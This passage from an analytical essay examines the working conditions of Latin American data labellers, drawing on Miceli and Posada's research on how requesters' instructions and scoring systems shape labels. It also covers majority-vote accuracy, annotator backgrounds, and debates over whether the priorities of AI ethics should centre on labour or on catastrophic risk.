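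Appen also has employees. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, gave the company's office in Imus, in the Philippines, four points out of ten. Staff there earn a fixed $278 a month, almost exactly what Fuentes Anaya made in a good month. This is above the local legal minimum, but Fairwork found too little evidence that it amounts to a living wage. Appen's managers argued that the living-wage figure should apply to a whole family's income, but the foundation that calculates the figure disagreed.

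About 9% of the workforce, or 129 employees, answered Fairwork's survey. Of these, 57% worried most of the time or always about covering their living costs. The employees earn a fixed salary, so they don't wait unpaid for tasks, but they have daily targets, which one in five struggled to meet.

Scale AI's Remotasks Plus programme fell between freelancing and employment. It ran in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021 and offered training and a minimum hourly wage, according to Posada, Quijano and Tubaro's *How do platforms pay data workers?* Many participants told MIT Technology Review that the company undercounted their hours. A few months into the programme, Scale stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week, and at the start of 2021 it cut bonuses. Many workers say they never received their final payment. Park replied that the company's records showed nothing outstanding, but one worker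 had screenshots of an eight-month dispute that an agent closed without paying her.

Some smaller firms that advertise stable wages lowered pay and lengthened hours during the pandemic as clients cut budgets. Miceli told MIT Technology Review that these firms' model might improve "the lives of 50 workers" without fixing the industry.

Requesters have a lot of influence over pay. The research group SOMO counted 18 suppliers of data work for Amazon alone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive. Big Tech should be held accountable*. The suppliers depend on a few large clients that can easily choose another supplier, so a supplier that pays more on principle risks losing orders. Google ended its contract with Appen after data workers in the United States asked for a raise from $10 to $14 an hour.

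### Generative AI and the supply of tasks

*Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* reports that workers and researchers told Rest of World that generative AI had made these jobs scarce and badly paid. This is plausible, since a model that can sort product photos leaves less of that work for people, but Fuentes Anaya's Appen queue, which used to have tasks around the clock, began to empty in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Uber had restricted access to Spare5, the pandemic was keeping people at home, and more workers were joining Appen.

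Platforms also ration work. *Where does AI come from?* describes one that limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects, partly to get a more varied workforce and partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. Some Venezuelan workers wrote scripts to get around the quota. Workers with an empty queue can't tell whether the cause is a quota, an influx of new workers or the automation of the task.

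Meanwhile, AFP reports that data work has "exploded" with generative AI, and Fairwork cites a forecast that the market will reach $17 billion by 2030. But much of the new work is different. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026) covers a study of 35 Europeans by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works. The participants work on Outlier, a Scale AI platform where people rate a chatbot's answers to real queries. This work takes a good command of the language and, on some subjects, expert knowledge. Someone who has spent years sorting photos with the help of Google Translate may not qualify for the English-language jobs.

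Hendrix reports Posada's argument that piecework conditions are now spreading even to doctors and lawyers. The study of Outlier is too small and too focused on Europe to show whether Latin Americans are getting a share of the new tasks. Fuentes Anaya gets some of them, such as judging whether an image is AI-generated, but in 2025 she was still competing with thousands of other workers for tasks that paid 5 to 25 cents each.

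## How platform rules shape labels, data quality and values

Fuentes Anaya speaks about the terms on which people label data. Miceli has also studied how those terms affect the labels, working with other scholars, chiefly Posada, and not with Fuentes Anaya. Miceli and her collaborators mainly argue that the companies ordering the data decide what counts as a correct label, and that the people labelling it can seldom risk contradicting them.

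### The data-production dispositif

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) examined three platforms operating in Venezuela, which they call Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub, and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires, which they call Alamo. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people who order data. They also did tasks on the platforms and watched teams at work in Buenos Aires.

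"Dispositif" is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of language, habits, institutions and objects that together make one view of the world seem like plain reality. His examples include prisons and the police. Miceli and Posada apply the term to the instructions, working relationships and software in data work, and they think the network would fail if any of these were missing. That seems right, since workers could ignore an instruction that nobody enforced.

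Their argument has four steps:

1. The requester writes its own categories into the instructions.
2. The labelling software offers only those categories, and performance scores penalize other answers.
3. Workers who depend on the income comply and rarely object.
4. The requester receives the labels as ground-truth data, with no record of any doubts.

### One instruction, followed through

One of the 210 documents belonged to a facial recognition project. Workers had to label the race of the person in each photo with exactly one of six options: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, or Ambiguous. They could use the last option only if they could not identify the person's race. Miceli and Posada say a US company devised the categories, and suggest it was thinking of the groups US law protects and so of its own legal risk. Many of the Latin American workers they interviewed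 thought this way of sorting people made no sense. A Black Venezuelan, for example, is Latino and not African American, but a worker who picks "Latinx or Hispanic" leaves no record that the person is Black.

On all three platforms, workers had to use the labels they were given and could not suggest others. Tasksource and Workerhub also displayed an accuracy score at the top of the screen. Platforms check answers by showing a worker the same item again to see if the label changes, and by comparing answers with already labelled data. They also compare workers with one another and treat the most common answer as correct, though Miceli and Posada base this last point on interviews and earlier research into Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker who privately disagreed with the race categories and labelled consistently would pass the repeat check but could still fail the other two.

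Workers can be banned for failing, but Juan, a Workerhub worker, lost his account even though his accuracy score was high. He said he never found out why, and that asking in the platform's chat channel could also get a person banned. Olivia, who works on Tasksource and pays for her own insulin, said she could not risk her only source of income. Tasksource also put recruits through unpaid week-long "boot camps", where trainers told one recruit, Cecilia, to "think like a machine and not like a human".

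So the worker picks the nearest option. The requester gets a photo with one racial label and uses it as ground-truth data. Miceli and Posada document the instruction, the workers' objections and the scoring methods, but they do not follow these photos into a finished product. The use as ground-truth data is therefore an inference, although requesters order labels for this purpose.

Other instructions in the collection had similar problems. In one task, "foreign language" meant any language except English. Gonzalo, another Workerhub worker, said that a sentence like "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under one requester's rules, but that a Latino would read it differently. Some gaps had little to do with culture. The requester of a road-scene task defined a label for pedestrians sitting on the ground but had to issue an update to cover people lying down, an alarming omission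 if the labels were for a self-driving car.

### The earlier study

The idea began with *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), a study of image annotation for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures. The researchers conducted 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork at two outsourcing companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. They drew on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of "symbolic power", the authority to impose meanings that people then accept as natural.

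In Sofia, the researchers watched a team sort faces by sex, four age groups and seven ethnicities, including "Caucasian", "Japanese" and "Afroamerican". Almost all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East. Ali, who managed the project, was surprised that the researchers thought the task might be difficult. "Everything is clear!" he said, zooming in on the skin around a person's eyes to show how he could tell they were over 65. Nobody on the team had asked him any questions. The company's founder said that if the team had been unsure, they would have asked the requester, because "we usually obey everything that they say".

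A team in Buenos Aires was free to invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. The workers found this stressful and spent much of their effort guessing what the requester would want. One reviewer said they were not used to "this kind of ambiguity".

The team in Sofia complied because its members mostly agreed with the categories, while many of the Venezuelan platform workers thought the categories were wrong and used them anyway because they needed the money. A channel for complaints would help improve labels where workers have objections they are afraid to voice, but it would do little for a team that sees nothing to object to.

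The 2022 paper is better read as an extension of the earlier study than as independent confirmation. Both seem to cover the same Buenos Aires company, since the wage, the fieldwork dates and several interviewees' code names match. Miceli and colleagues also say they chose companies employing vulnerable people partly because they expected tensions over power to be more visible there. This is a sensible way to study how such tensions work, but not how common they are across the industry.

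### Why agreement is not accuracy

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a platform treats the majority answer as correct. A requester wants to find hate speech in Spanish-language posts and instructs workers to choose "hate speech" if a post contains a word from a list of slurs, and "none" otherwise. One post uses a Colombian insult for Venezuelans that is not on the list. Three workers follow the instruction and choose "none". The other two live in Colombia, recognize the insult and choose "hate speech". The platform stores "none" and marks those two workers as wrong. When a similar post comes up a week later, the two choose "none" to avoid being marked wrong again.

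| | First post | Similar post a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3 "none", 2 "hate speech" | 5 "none" |
| Label stored | "none" | "none" |
| Workers who agree with the majority | 60% | 100% |
| Workers who recognize the insult in their answer | 40% | 0% |

Agreement measures how many workers gave the same answer, so the requester needs a standard independent of their vote to measure accuracy. The label "none" is accurate by the requester's own definition if the requester only wants to find the words on its list, but Colombian users will dispute that label if the finished model is sold to them as a hate-speech detector.

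Majority voting works well against random mistakes. If five workers each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But if a flawed instruction cuts each worker's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time, less often than a single worker.

The calculation also assumes that workers answer independently, but the scoring gives them a reason not to. According to Miceli and Posada, workers write guides for one another partly so that nobody strays from the majority. Casilli said in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* that the designers of AI models justify stopping workers from discussing tasks by saying that such coordination could bias the labels. He thinks the ban also keeps workers from developing solidarity. Both explanations are plausible. But many workers also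 need the guides because the instructions come in English or in a faulty machine translation, which requesters could fix by paying for a proper translation.

Hidden test questions raise a similar difficulty. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) used labels from workers hired through the platform Figure Eight. Workers answered ten test items on the first page, and one in ten items on each of the next four pages was a test. Of the 711 people who started, 555 passed the checks and contributed labels, and a third of those were in Venezuela. Requesters need some protection against people who click at random, but if the test items are matters of opinion, the tests will also remove careful workers who disagree with the requester.

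Some researchers are more cautious about judging labels. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz et al. (2026) asked 25 people, including psychologists, parents and adolescents, to identify attempts at social influence, and compared their answers between rounds. Because there was no agreed set of correct answers, the team refused to treat a change in the labels as good or bad without qualitative evidence.

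### What experiments can add

Miceli's interviews are good evidence of how workers come to comply, but not of how much error this causes, because neither study compares labels from people who depend on the income with labels from people who don't. Miceli and Posada also recruited their platform workers through online worker groups, whose members may be more critical than average. A researcher could test the effect directly by giving the same items to two similar groups, threatening only one with bans, and checking both sets of labels against a standard the requester didn't write.

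Experiments have tested parts of the argument. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 people to label images under clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is an example of a clear rule, while a ban on "excessive" speed is a vague standard. Everyone received £4.50, and some people in each group could also earn £3 for accuracy. Clear rules raised accuracy by 14% compared with vague standards, and the bonus raised it by 3%.

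People who got both clear rules and a bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%. They were also the slowest, taking 32% longer per image than people with vague standards and no bonus, so there is no sign that the extra money led to faster, sloppier work. But Laux and colleagues tested a bonus for accuracy, not a higher basic wage, so their experiment cannot show whether someone in Fuentes Anaya's position would label better if each task paid more.

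The result supports Miceli's view that instructions strongly influence labels, but it does not show that the instructions are good. In an experiment like this, "accurate" means matching the answers the researchers consider correct. A clearer version of the race instruction would probably raise workers' scores too, but the categories would fit Venezuelans no better.

Time pressure seems to harm label quality less than one might expect, at least for simple images. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim and Huang (2024) limited how long workers could view each image. The limit affected performance less as viewing time increased, and combining several workers' answers still produced good data and identified the images that needed more time. This suggests that some working conditions may be bad for workers but make little difference to the labels requesters receive.

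Miceli and Posada have some evidence that better conditions improve quality. All the requesters they interviewed said that platforms were cheaper but outsourcing companies produced better data, which the requesters credited to stable teams and direct contact with managers. Employment could partly explain the difference, but so could the chance to ask questions or the higher price. Miceli and Posada suggest that improving conditions might cost requesters less than correcting biased datasets afterwards, but they do not test this.

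### Do annotators' backgrounds matter?

The two Colombians in the invented example disagreed with the others because of something they knew. In studies of real annotators, some researchers have found that labels vary with country, race, gender or age, while others have looked for such differences and found none. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also summarizes conflicting findings from earlier work, particularly on gender.

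In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four English-language datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive posts. In two of them, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on the ratings by itself. Earlier researchers had found such effects in the offensiveness data. Maurer and colleagues think their results may differ because they accounted for some individuals rating more harshly than others. Otherwise, a few harsh raters who happen to be older can make age seem to be the cause.

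Annotators' backgrounds did matter in combination with the text. In the offensiveness data, for instance, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. This fits the invented example, in which the Colombians would label most posts like everyone else and differ only on the few that contain a local insult. An average over thousands of posts could easily hide that difference. The patterns also varied a lot between datasets, so these results are a poor guide to tasks such as drawing boxes around cars.

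### The case for uniform instructions

Requesters have good reasons to want all annotators to follow the same rules. If one annotator labels a vehicle a van and another labels an identical one a car, a system trained on their work will learn the inconsistency. Developers also need stable definitions to compare this year's model with last year's. And when a rule is written down, someone can find a mistake in it and correct it for everyone, as the requester did with the pedestrians lying on the ground.

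Many workers want clear rules too. In an experiment by Laux and colleagues, people given clear rules reported trouble with 22% fewer images than people given vague standards. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardization is not harmful in itself and that it gave the annotators they met some orientation, but they object to standards that serve only profit.

Uniform rules are therefore compatible with most of what Miceli wants. The disagreement is over who may question and change them. Clickrating already let workers comment on some tasks, and Miceli and Posada recommend that other platforms do the same. In the invented example, the two Colombians could have used a comment box to report the missing slur, provided they knew that doing so would not hurt their scores. The requester could then have added the slur to the list for all five workers.

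### Bias, power and the priorities of AI ethics

Miceli thinks researchers spend too much effort on the prejudices of individual annotators. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) borrows the phrase "studying up" from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged her colleagues to study elites as well as the poor. It opens with Facebook's "real name" policy, under which an algorithm rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America. More varied training data might have reduced the errors, but Miceli and her coauthors would also ask who gets to decide what a real name is and whether Facebook needs the policy.

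They accept that work on reducing bias sometimes prevents harm, but object that it can leave the important decisions untouched. A facial recognition system may identify everyone accurately and still be dangerous if an oppressive government controls it. They want the documentation of a dataset to describe the conditions under which people made it. The 2020 study suggests, for example, recording whose reasoning lies behind the categories and who settled disagreements. Many requesters would resist because they regard such information as a trade secret.

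In an interview with Garabano (2023), in *Trabajadores de la inteligencia artificial*, Miceli said more bluntly that people should stop treating these problems as computational or ethical and treat them as problems of concentrated power. In her view, AI ethics borrows too much from a philosophical tradition that does not question power. She also said that even someone who cared only about better AI should want better working conditions, because separating the people who make the data from the people who build the models is bad for both.

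Williams, Miceli and Gebru argued in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (October 2022) that talk of machines going rogue distracts the public from the workers whom AI companies exploit. They want AI ethics to focus on ending that exploitation and to support workers who organize across borders. They argue that harmful systems would spread more slowly if companies could not exploit cheap labour. In a 2023 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli added that any harm from AI, present or future, results directly from deliberate human decisions.

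They are right that annotators deserve far more attention, but this does not make catastrophic risks a distraction. Williams and colleagues called superintelligent machines with their own agency "far from reality". AI systems have since become much more capable and independent, so that claim needs a new defence. Better working conditions would not remove the danger either. A well-paid annotator with a secure contract could produce excellent labels for a system its developers cannot control, just as accurate labels can improve a surveillance system. Developers' deliberate decisions can also have results they neither intend nor foresee, and preventing those results takes technical work as well as a fairer distribution of power. Annotators could help with that work because they often notice errors in instructions that requesters have missed, but they currently risk losing their accounts if they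 report them.
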